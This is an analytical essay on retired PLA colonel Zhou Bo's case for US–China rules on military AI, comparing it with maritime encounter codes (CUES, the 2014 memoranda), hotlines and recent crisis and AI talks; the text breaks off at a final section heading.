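# Zhou Bo's Case for US–China Rules on Military AI Modelled on Military Crisis Management

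## Who Zhou Bo is and what he says about military AI

Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes in English, mostly for foreign newspapers and magazines, often about relations between the Chinese and American militaries. He thinks the two can compete without fighting if they copy what the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, by keeping their officers in contact, agreeing how ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and continuing to add similar arrangements. In 2021 he extended the idea to artificial intelligence.

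Military AI includes more than drones. An AI-enabled system is any weapon, vehicle, sensor or command tool in which AI software performs part of the sensing, deciding or acting. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, whether it is remotely piloted or acts by itself. A crewed warship may therefore rely heavily on AI while a drone uses little or none. Zhou discusses AI only briefly and seldom specifies which kind of system he means. He writes in far more detail about encounters at sea, and readers can easily mistake those details for part of his views on AI.

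### From the air force to Tsinghua

Zhou joined the military in 1979 and first served in the air force's Guangzhou command, according to his CISS biography. From 1993 he worked in the foreign-affairs offices of the Ministry of National Defense, where he handled South Asia, then West Asia and Africa. He was defence attaché in Namibia from 2006 to 2009 and rose to direct the ministry's Centre for Security Cooperation. In *Should the World Fear China?*, a collection of 102 of his essays, Zhou (2025) recounts that he retired in 2020 after 41 years of service, 27 of them in these posts. He began writing as a hobby in 2013.

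Zhou's job was to deal with foreign militaries. In *How many military bases does Beijing need?*, a podcast interview with the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, he recalled leading a Chinese delegation to the Pentagon to discuss the law on freedom of navigation. After a couple of days, the two sides had established that they both accepted the concept, but they agreed on almost nothing else. He now proposes that China and the United States cooperate on freedom of navigation where they have no dispute, as they did against pirates in the Gulf of Aden.

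No public evidence shows that Zhou helped negotiate the 2014 memoranda, the two US–China defence understandings on notifying major military activities and on safe behaviour in air and sea encounters. The parties named in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) are the Pentagon and China's defence ministry, where Zhou worked, and the National Interest's *MOUs* describes several rounds of talks in Beijing and Washington. But Zhou does not claim a part in the memoranda when he recounts his career, and his biography does not mention them. Seven months before the signing, Zhou (2014) wrote in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* that the two sides might reach the agreements "if possible at all". That sounds like an onlooker, though a serving officer close to the talks would have had every reason to write the same way. His byline at the time gave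 only an honorary fellowship at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, although by his own dates he was still at the ministry. The safest description is that he worked in the institution that negotiated the memoranda and publicly supported the result.

It is also unclear how official he is now. He calls the opinions in his book "completely mine", and thanks the ministry's Office for International Military Cooperation in the same sentence. When the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) interviewed him, it attached the usual notice that the views were his own. He told the Stimson Center that as a scholar he is "much more liberal" in whom he can befriend than he was in office. But his CISS biography describes him speaking as a PLA delegate at the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore and the Munich Security Conference, the two big annual gatherings of defence officials, and supervising foreign officers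 at the PLA's National Defense University. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the centre that employs him.

His articles are therefore decent evidence of what a well-connected former insider thinks is sensible and feels free to say abroad, but they don't commit the Chinese government to anything. He often separates his own views from the government's with phrases such as "my hope is my government would". Readers who want China's official position on military AI need to consult official documents.

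### Crisis management, confidence-building and rules of the road

Crisis management means preventing incidents between militaries and keeping those that happen from escalating. The United States and China were late to take up the second task. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou (2021) thought it notable that, at a Crisis Communications Working Group meeting in October 2020, defence officials from the two countries used the word "crisis" for the first time, rather than "accidents", and discussed what to do after an incident. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* includes among the existing tools a 1998 agreement on maritime consultation, a defence telephone link set up in 2008 and the 2014 memoranda.

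A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces. Examples include giving advance notice of an exercise, agreeing on procedures and exchanging information. For AI, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021) had in mind standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. It thought these could make inadvertent conflict less likely, though they were "not a panacea".

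Rules of the road are agreements on how ships, aircraft or other systems behave when they meet, such as keeping a safe distance and speed and not pointing fire-control radar at the other vessel. Of these, Zhou has written most warmly about the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which 21 Pacific navies adopted in April 2014.

Zhou uses "confidence-building measures" more loosely than most specialists do. His Cold War examples in the 2021 article are the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which were all about capping weapons and which most specialists would call arms control. The difference matters for AI because a ban on some use of AI affects each side's arsenal, while a promise to announce drone exercises does not. Zhou has asked for both kinds of measure at different times.

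### What he has said about AI, in order

Zhou makes his case most fully in the article that the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published in February 2021, a few months after the working group's first meeting. Most of it is about ships, aircraft and the case for "professionalism", by which Zhou means trained crews and officers who keep talking. He then argues that as the gap between the US and Chinese militaries narrows, they need to discuss "strategic equilibrium" in cyber, AI and space.

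Zhou says neither the United States nor China should launch cyberattacks on critical networks such as military command and control, and that the two might eventually exchange lists of targets that are off limits in all circumstances. He points to 2013, when Washington and Moscow linked their computer emergency teams, agreed to warn each other of cyber exercises and set up a hotline between the White House and the Kremlin.

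Zhou's article devotes three sentences to AI. He writes that if nobody can prevent its use in weapons, China and the United States could take the lead in "building international norms" and in making military systems that use AI less dangerous. He says they should do so soon, while the technology is young, because militaries will be less willing to give up its advantages once they have built it into their systems at great cost, an argument he takes from John R. Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. The article contains no AI measure comparable to the exercise warnings or the target lists, though it ends by saying that competitors need a long list of confidence-building measures. The newspaper's summary above the article links AI to Cold War practice more directly than Zhou's text does, by urging the two countries to repeat that practice in cyber, AI and space.

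On 29 April 2024 he gave the same newspaper an interview that covered the South China Sea, Ukraine and Gaza. CISS's published summary, *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*, paraphrases him as saying that AI could play a key role in future conflicts and that China and the United States need to keep it out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons. He also stressed the value of talks between the two militaries. This proposal differs from the 2021 one because it would ban some uses of AI altogether, though the summary names no area apart from nuclear weapons. Half a year later Xi and Biden pledged that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zhou's view on that point is close to the official position, but this is not evidence that he influenced it.

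In the Stimson Center's *What China Wants* (2026), a second podcast interview, released on 14 January, Zhou made predictions about AI but no proposals. The subject came up at the end, about 43 minutes in, when the host asked whether AI was the foundation of state power or the death knell of civilization. Zhou answered that it was already changing everyone's life and that nobody could be sure how it would evolve. He expects the United States and China to dominate the arms trade because they dominate the application of AI, and he expects drones to do more and more of the fighting. He mentioned an official video of the J-20, China's best fighter, flying in formation with a drone, and guessed that in ten years perhaps a third of aircraft would be uncrewed. Zhou did not say so, but if he is roughly right, many of the encounters he worries about will involve a drone on at least one side.

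Later in 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lectured at Tsinghua and called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. Zhou, who attended, wanted China and the United States, the two countries that dominate AI, to lead in writing the rules and not wait for Europe, Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'*. He had said much the same in 2021. In his remarks on AI, he returns most consistently to the two powers' leading role and develops the content of the rules least.

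### The missing link between CUES and AI

Zhou does not name CUES, the 2014 memoranda or a hotline as a model for AI in any of these statements. The 2021 article mentions a hotline, but only in its passage on cyber. The index of his book also suggests that he does not make this connection. It lists eight pages for AI and fourteen for CUES, with none in common. AI shares no page with the memoranda either. It shares one with the 1998 maritime agreement, but that may mean only that both appear in the same list.

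The nearest thing to a link between military AI and crisis management is an opinion piece Zhou wrote in early 2023, after a Chinese J-11 fighter and an American RC-135 surveillance plane flew within metres of each other over the South China Sea. According to Chan, in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, Zhou wanted an arrangement like the one Washington and Moscow had, and called on both militaries to build confidence "in new fields". AI is very likely one of those fields. The book's index lists the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement two pages before a page that mentions AI, Brookings and Zhou's own centre, apparently in the same essay. A mention of his centre's expert dialogue on AI would fit there. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, describe participants in such a dialogue working through scenarios with autonomous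 weapons and agreeing on 25 terms, while admitting that falling trust made confidence-building measures uncertain.

The link between encounter rules and AI is an inference from two strands of Zhou's work. In one, he recommends confidence-building measures for dangerous rivalries in general, among which he counts AI. In the other, he explains how one kind of measure works for ships and aircraft. He can fairly be said to want confidence-building measures for military AI, but he has not called for a CUES for AI. CNAS (2024) does go that far, proposing confidence-building measures for American and Chinese uncrewed systems to avoid dangerous incidents between them.

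### The argument in four premises

Put together, the two strands make an argument that he has nowhere set out in full. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. The main danger between the two militaries is a clash that neither intends.
2. Encounter rules have reduced such clashes.
3. Similar rules can cover AI-enabled systems.
4. Both militaries have reason to keep them.

Zhou has warned of unintended clashes for years. Zhou (2020), in *The risk of China-US military conflict is worryingly high*, described a war that the United States and China could "sleepwalk into", and recalled that an American and a Chinese destroyer came within 41 metres of each other in 2018. In an interview summarised in CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Speaks to Japan Times*, he judged an accident or miscalculation in the South China Sea a more likely trigger for conflict than Taiwan. But he weakens this premise in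 the introduction to his book, where he writes that even a deadly collision would not necessarily lead to conflict, and that only Taiwan could drag the two countries into a full-blown one. On that view, rules for military encounters address the most probable incident, but the worst war would probably start some other way.

Zhou's main evidence that rules reduce clashes is the 1972 agreement. His 2014 article quotes John Lehman, who said in 1985, when he was US Navy secretary, that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Zhou also cites the 2020 brawl between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley, where neither side tried to shoot. He says the confidence-building agreements on that border worked "to a certain extent", and that qualification seems about right, since the fight killed 24 men.

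Zhou offers the least support for his premise about AI. In 2014 he mentioned American drones, but only among the craft that come to watch the Chinese coast. His explanation of why rules work is about people. He wrote in 2021 that a safe distance depends on visibility, manoeuvrability and an understanding of the other crew's intentions, which is why he wants serious discussions and regular training in good seamanship. He has not explained who would be responsible for good seamanship when software steers a vessel.

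Both sides plausibly have reason to keep the rules, since neither wants an accidental war and both defence ministers were anxious enough in 2020 to agree to keep communications open. But Drew Thompson, who used to manage the Pentagon's relations with the Chinese military, doubts that the Soviet precedent applies. He told the South China Morning Post that Washington and Moscow began negotiating their agreement after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, and that China and the United States are not in a cold war. Zhou partly agrees, conceding in the 2021 article that China and the United States have neither the buffer zones nor the balance of mutually assured destruction that steadied the Cold War superpowers. He also expects a stronger PLA to become more determined to check American patrols.

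With AI, the incentive may also shrink over time. If Allen is right that militaries will not give up capabilities they have paid for, rules restricting those capabilities were easier to agree on in 2021, when Zhou called military AI "nascent", than they are now. The Chinese air force now shows off its best fighter flying beside a drone. Rules that only govern behaviour in an encounter require less of militaries and may be less affected by the delay.

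## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

A meeting between two ships under CUES illustrates what Zhou admires in encounter rules. A Japanese blog post, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), reproduces the English and Japanese text of the version that the navies approved in Qingdao on 22 April 2014.

### Two warships meet

Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate meet unexpectedly in the South China Sea. One calls the other by radio, in English, on VHF channel 16. An officer who cannot identify the other ship addresses it as "unknown station" and adds details such as its position, course and speed, so that the right crew answers. Both ships give their nationality and a name, hull number or call sign. The captains may then exchange positions and describe the manoeuvres they intend, but CUES does not require them to share anything. A fixed vocabulary of signals helps them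 avoid confusion. They also use the flags, lights and horns of the international collision regulations, which bind every ship, when they are in sight of each other or in fog.

Under CUES, captains should keep a safe distance and a speed that leaves time to act and room to stop. CUES gives no figure for a safe distance but lists seven factors to weigh, including visibility, traffic, engine reliability, crew training and how well each captain understands the other's intentions. Zhou's 2021 account of what makes a distance safe closely follows this list. A ship sailing alone should stay clear of a formation, though the ships in the formation must also be ready to avoid a collision.

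The rules that matter most for escalation cover actions that the other crew might mistake for an attack. A prudent commander "might generally avoid" aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at the other ship. Fire-control radar guides weapons to a target, so a crew that detects it cannot easily tell whether the other ship is bluffing or about to fire. Commanders should also avoid firing rockets or other objects towards the other ship, shining lights onto its bridge, using lasers harmfully, and staging aerobatics or mock attacks nearby.

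CUES sets no penalty for a captain who ignores it. The code is not a treaty, navies adopt it voluntarily, and the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, the forum that produced it, does not arbitrate disputes. A month after the vote, Zhao (2014), in *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from China's National Defense University, promised that China would "strictly abide by" the code. Zhao then described three possible encounters. In one, both navies follow CUES. CUES has no remedy for the other two, in which one side takes safe measures and calls the other but gets no reply, or neither side considers the code.

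### Which ships and which waters

The code covers warships, submarines, naval supply ships and naval aircraft, including uncrewed aircraft. It leaves out coast guards and fishing militias, which is a large gap in these waters. Williams (2021), in *What's Next for U.S.-China Military Relations?*, cites an analysis that found Chinese maritime law-enforcement vessels took part in 73 per cent of 70 major incidents in the South China Sea since 2010.

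Any coast guard could adopt CUES. Zlomek (2021), a US Coast Guard captain, reports in *The Siren’s Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* that the service follows CUES when operating under the Indo-Pacific Command, but found no other coast guard that follows it. Beijing and Washington discussed a separate coast guard code in 2016 but still had none by 2021. Williams suspects that Beijing sees little to gain from one because most encounters near China involve the US Navy, so China would restrain its coast guard and militia and get little restraint in return.

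It is harder to say where the code applies. Le Mière (2014), in *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*, described it as a code for meetings beyond territorial waters, but the code's definition of an encounter contains no such limit. Ton (2017), in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, calls the geographical scope unclear. The question became practical in October 2015, when the destroyer USS Lassen sailed through the territorial limits that China asserts around its artificial islands, Marine Link reported. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, some experts were unsure whether the code covered all waters or only those that both sides recognise as international. If the second reading is right, CUES does not apply in the places where American and Chinese captains have most to disagree about.

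### Zhou's case in April 2014

Zhou published his article on CUES four days after the vote. He called the vote unanimous, although the U.S. Pacific Fleet reported only "an overwhelming majority". He also did not mention that China had changed its position. According to Le Mière, it was the only country to reject the code at the previous symposium, in 2012.

Zhou argued that officers on the spot needed rules they could use at once. The hotline served only top commanders, and the maritime safety talks took place three times a year. He cited three incidents. In April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the EP-3 to land on the island. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, also off Hainan. In late 2013 the cruiser USS Cowpens narrowly avoided a collision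 with a Chinese landing ship, which, by Zhou's account, was trying to keep the cruiser away from the aircraft carrier Liaoning.

The 2009 Impeccable and 2013 Cowpens incidents are odd examples for a code about unplanned encounters, which CUES defines as happening "casually or unexpectedly", because the Chinese ships were there to obstruct the Americans. Zlomek counts five vessels around the Impeccable, of which two were fishing boats and two belonged to law-enforcement agencies. Only the fifth, a navy intelligence ship, would have come under the code. In the Cowpens case, both captains could have cited CUES. The Chinese captain could have argued that a lone ship should keep clear of a formation, and the American that ships should not hinder each other's passage.

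Zhou's best precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships deliberately bumped one another, and ships and aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the two governments signed the agreement at the Moscow summit four years later. Zhou notes that many of the agreement's articles resemble those of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). After the *Impeccable* incident, FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) also used this precedent, calling for a similar agreement between the United States and China.

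The evidence that the 1972 agreement worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lehman, the navy secretary whom Zhou quotes, was in a position to know, but he gave no count when he said incidents were "way down". Relations between Washington and Moscow had also improved in the early 1970s for other reasons, which might account for some of the drop. Still, Lehman was speaking in 1985, after several years of renewed hostility, so the calmer behaviour at sea had apparently outlasted the détente in which the two governments made the agreement.

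### The 2014 memoranda and their annexes

China had long opposed an agreement with the United States on military encounters, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. According to The Diplomat (2020), the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set no firm rules of conduct and only committed the two sides to discuss possible ones. But they signed both memoranda in November 2014.

The memorandum on rules of behaviour is voluntary and builds on the collision regulations, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation and CUES, all of which are cited in the preamble published by the Department of Defense. The National Interest read the memorandum as a sign that the United States wanted to bring China fully into the rules-based maritime order. To get it signed, the negotiators set aside their dispute over military activity in the exclusive economic zone, the band of sea up to 200 nautical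 miles from a coast. The memorandum covers "military vessels", a wider term than the "naval ships" of CUES. Zlomek argues that it could therefore apply to the China Coast Guard, which has answered to the Central Military Commission since 2018.

In September 2015 the two sides added an annex on encounters between aircraft. Glaser (2015) explains in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* that pilots should identify themselves, state their intentions in English, and refrain from rude language and gestures. The intercepting pilot should keep a safe separation, and the other pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Like CUES, the annex sets no fixed distance. Glaser thought that sensible, but worried that it left split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots who often lacked experience. Several provisions apply only "if mission permits", and the two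 air forces had no plans to practise any of them, whereas their navies had already rehearsed CUES together.

Glaser nevertheless called the deal a landmark. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, thought it worse than no deal. They argue that international law already obliges military pilots to fly with due regard for other aircraft, and that the annex weakens this duty by saying only what pilots "should" do. They also object that the clause on reckless manoeuvres helps China blame slow American surveillance planes for collisions with its fighters, as China did in 2001. The legal harm is hard to demonstrate. Their more practical objection, that pilots who ignore a binding rule will not obey a voluntary one, looks stronger now than in 2015.

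Despite its name, the other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), does not require either side to announce an exercise or a deployment. Its first annex provides for the two ministries to brief each other on defence white papers, strategy documents and major speeches. Its second provides for them to invite each other to observe exercises, with at least eight weeks' notice. Officers of about colonel's rank review the results once a year, and either side can withdraw by writing to the other. A later annex, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, covers crisis calls over the defence telephone link.

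### Have encounters become safer?

According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Admiral Michelle Howard of the US Navy said that the USS Fort Worth and a Chinese warship followed CUES when they met in the South China Sea, and that the encounter was professional. The two navies had agreed beforehand to use the code if they met. But in 2018, four years after both navies adopted it, a US and a Chinese destroyer came within 41 metres of each other.

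Glaser counted at least five unsafe intercepts in the air in 2014. In the worst, a Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of an American P-8 patrol plane and rolled to show its weapons (Kraska and Pedrozo put the distance at 50 feet). Such intercepts became less frequent over the following year. But between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, the Pentagon recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft, according to Flying's *DOD*. The 315th Airlift Wing reported that Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, put the total at nearly 300 when allied and partner aircraft were included. In one case that Flying describes, a Chinese pilot closed to 40 feet and also broke the rule on courtesy by answering a radio call with an expletive.

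Those seem to be the latest public totals. The risk has probably persisted, because the U.S. Department of Defense expects the two forces to operate close together increasingly often (*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, 2025).

The Chinese writer Wang Xue, in RSIS's *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2024), cites a Chinese monitoring group's count of about 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2023, around 100 of which came near the mainland or Hainan. Wang considers most encounters safe and professional, and blames the danger on how close the Americans come. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, writes in CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023) that the two militaries meet more than ten times a day in the waters around China.

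The American and Chinese accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ten encounters a day come to about 7,300 over two years, and 180 risky intercepts would be roughly 2.5 per cent of that total. The comparison is crude, since Hu's figure includes ships and the Pentagon alone decides what counts as risky. But it suggests that the great majority of encounters are routine, and that a risky one in the air happens about every four days.

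Neither the fall nor the later rise is strong evidence about the effect of the rules. The fall that Glaser reported came before the air annex existed, and may be partly due to the 2014 memorandum or to the attention both leaders were paying to the subject during the talks. The rise came when all these rules were in force, but relations had also deteriorated, and China suspended the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Pentagon may also have changed its categories between the two periods. It had a reason to publicise intercepts in 2023, when it released images of them shortly before its annual report on China, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Declassifies Hundreds Chinese Intercepts* notes.

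Nobody publishes the total number of encounters each year, so a rise in bad ones may only reflect more flying and sailing. Chinese military activity rose again in 2025, according to CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*.

The rise does show that the rules cannot restrain a military that wants to intimidate. A pilot who flashes his missiles from 40 feet away is doing so deliberately. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that CUES could only avert accidents caused by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive" captains in open waters. The rules still have a use, because intimidation at such close range can easily end in a collision that nobody ordered.

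### The limits Zhou sees

Zhou wrote in 2021 that talks between the American and Chinese militaries had been stuck in a "Catch-22" for more than two decades. The Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could meet safely, while the Chinese wanted encounters in what they regard as Chinese waters to stop. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away." According to Hu, Beijing thinks a code of conduct for these encounters would be like "giving seat belts to speeders", because it would make American patrols less risky and so easier to continue.

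The seat-belt comparison is a good line, but the pilot who died in 2001 was Chinese, so the rules would protect both sides. The objection still explains why better drafting will not settle the matter. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) made the same point, that neither the memorandum nor the air annex addresses the dispute that causes the encounters. Hu proposes beginning on uncontested high seas and moving to disputed waters once the two sides have built up practice and trust. That seems workable, but it postpones the rules where they matter most.

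Zhou also thinks Washington and Moscow had an easier task because clearly defined spheres of influence kept them from confronting each other directly. China and the United States have no such division, and he doesn't want one. He told The Wire China in 2025 that spheres of influence are expensive to build and very hard to maintain. He may overstate this difference, since American and Soviet warships still met often enough to need an agreement. Each navy shadowed the other, which gave them a rough symmetry that China and the United States lack. Off the Chinese coast, the Americans do most of the approaching and the Chinese most of the intercepting, so the same rule would require them to give up different things.

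Zhou does not expect the rules to prevent another deadly collision like the one in 2001. In the introduction to his book, which appears in Pekingnology's *Zhou Bo on Should the World Fear China? (Book Excerpt)*, he assumes that one is "only a matter of time" because neither side will back down in the South China Sea, though he hopes he is wrong.

Zhou told The Wire China that a war over Taiwan would not begin by accident, because Beijing, Taipei and Washington examine every word and every move. If he is right, governments would have to prevent it by political means, and he proposes that Beijing should be able to keep believing in peaceful reunification.

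But governments that watch each other's words closely can still have little control over what a ship's captain does in the next minute. Zhou himself writes that Chinese fighters now regularly cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which both sides used to observe. In 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the strait. The Center for Maritime Strategy found it ironic that Xi had once championed the memorandum on such encounters. An accident there is surely possible, so Zhou's claim is more plausible if he means that an accident alone would not start a war.

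### Soldiers who did not shoot

Zhou's other example of rules that worked is from land, the Galwan Valley brawl of June 2020, in which Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with stones, clubs and fists. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, also gave the border agreements some credit at the time, saying that Indian troops were carrying firearms but did not use them because of long-standing practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements. They apparently kept to a rule the two governments had made decades earlier, even as their comrades were being killed. Fear of a wider war between two nuclear powers must also have helped, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the agreements.

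The agreements failed to stop the fight, so the example supports only the claim that crisis management can keep an incident from growing. The rule against firing is also simpler than most of those in CUES. Everyone nearby knows whether a soldier has fired, but two captains can honestly disagree about whether 500 metres was a safe distance. The closest equivalent in CUES is the advice against aiming weapons and fire-control radar. Even so, the rule did not hold for long on the border. In September 2020, China and India accused each other of firing warning shots.

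## Hotlines, official talks and the nuclear pledge

If an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide despite the encounter rules, the two governments have to talk. In 2014 Zhou thought they were badly equipped to do so. He wrote that the military hotline served only top commanders and was "responsive rather than proactive".

### Who answers the call

A hotline lets one side quickly explain that a collision was an accident, say what its rescue ships are about to do, and ask the other side to hold its aircraft back. The caller cannot prove these claims, but if someone with authority answers, a minister who hears them within the hour has less reason to prepare for an attack.

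Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the Chinese end of the hotline in an interview with Mishra (2024), published as *China*. A telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, reportedly receives the message first and then decides which military body should get it, such as PLA headquarters or the office that deals with foreign militaries. An American defence secretary using the hotline would therefore reach the telecommunications office before reaching a counterpart, though Tong Zhao warns that the details are poorly documented.

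Zhou's word "responsive" fits most hotline calls, since people seldom call until something has gone wrong. One exception is General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, who called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021. He later told the Senate that intelligence had suggested the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that he had wanted to assure them none was coming. Those calls were about as proactive as hotline calls can be, and they took place at the top level, which Zhou found too narrow.

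Lines between lower-ranking officers would be faster. Tong Zhao points to a space link that lets an American operations centre warn its Chinese counterpart that two satellites may collide, without going through embassies or the foreign ministry. He also mentions proposals for a line between China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, and the US Indo-Pacific Command.

The space link is probably the better model for accidents involving AI, because the messages are technical and neither side loses face by receiving one. Such messages may matter because governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Xiao Qian makes this point in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the centre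 that employs Zhou. A prompt call would help if the caller knew what had gone wrong. But when a machine-learning system fails, the caller may not know yet, and a government with something to hide would also claim not to know.

### Contact in good times and bad

The Crisis Communications Working Group first met in October 2020. China cut much of its contact with the US military on 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Its foreign ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Beijing argued that Washington had ignored its repeated warnings on Taiwan, which China considers its most important interest, and could not expect normal military relations afterwards. The White House called the decision irresponsible because the risk of an accident was higher than usual that week.

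In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Mishra recalls that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the crisis line, but Wei did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said the United States had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation by attacking what the ministry called a civilian airship. Washington objected that the line is meant for times of tension, and it was surely right. But China's defence minister does not command the armed forces, and Wei may have had nothing to say until the party leadership had settled on a position.

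Later that year Beijing also refused a meeting between Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, citing American sanctions on Li for buying Russian weapons. Washington replied that the sanctions did not prevent the two from talking.

Beijing appears to treat military contact as dependent on good relations, while Washington treats it as a precaution against bad ones. Beijing also took this approach with Taipei. According to Tong Zhao, China set up a high-level hotline with Taiwan in 2015 and suspended it the next year, when a president less friendly to unification took office. He traces China's reluctance about such contact to a disagreement with Western countries over which military behaviour is risky.

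Biden and Xi restored contact at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed the following April. The recovery was fragile. Within days of the nuclear pledge in November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in a year according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). Beijing blamed American support for Taiwan.

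The working-level talks have since held up better. When officers met in Shanghai in April 2025, the Chinese side repeated that American reconnaissance and intensive exercises near China could cause misunderstandings, according to China Daily's *China, US hold maritime military security talks in Shanghai* (2025). In November 2026 they met there again, combining the year's second working group with the annual session, and reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum on encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The talks are apparently back to the three meetings a year that Zhou found too few.

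The crisis group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American delegation, and a senior colonel led the Chinese one. They discussed "additional channels" for communicating in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The United States describes the group as annual. China's defence ministry called this its fourth meeting, in a statement carried in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If the ministry counts from 2020, the group has met in about half the years since.

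A more formal arrangement may follow. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

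This record supports Zhou's complaint, though the rank of the officers the hotline connects may be a smaller problem than its dependence on political permission. A line between theatre commanders would save hours on an ordinary day, but it would have been no use in August 2022, when Beijing cancelled the theatre commanders' talks along with others. An AI hotline that depends on the same permission will probably fail at the same times.

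### The official talks on AI

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks Geneva made AI a standing item on the two governments' agenda. This seems overstated, since two years passed before Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing in May 2026, agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

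On the eve of that summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommended that the two countries plan and rehearse how they would communicate in an emergency caused by AI. It suggested that this could lead to an "AI hotline", which the American summit team had already floated.

China's commerce ministry announced that China and the US had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump then agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House refers to both using "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

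Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants a channel through which either government can quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its AI models. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison is premature, because operators in Washington and Moscow test their line every hour and know whom to alert. The US and Chinese governments had promised another exchange in November, but by early December they had apparently not reported holding one.

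These talks also leave out most of the people Zhou wants to involve. Treasury and commerce officials discuss AI, while the military officers who discuss collisions apparently don't bring it up. AI appears in neither the Chinese summary of the Shanghai session nor the American summary of the crisis group's meeting. An incident channel for AI models would suit a case where a company's software broke into a foreign network. If a naval drone rammed a frigate, it is unclear whether officials would use that channel or the military one.

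### What the nuclear pledge covers

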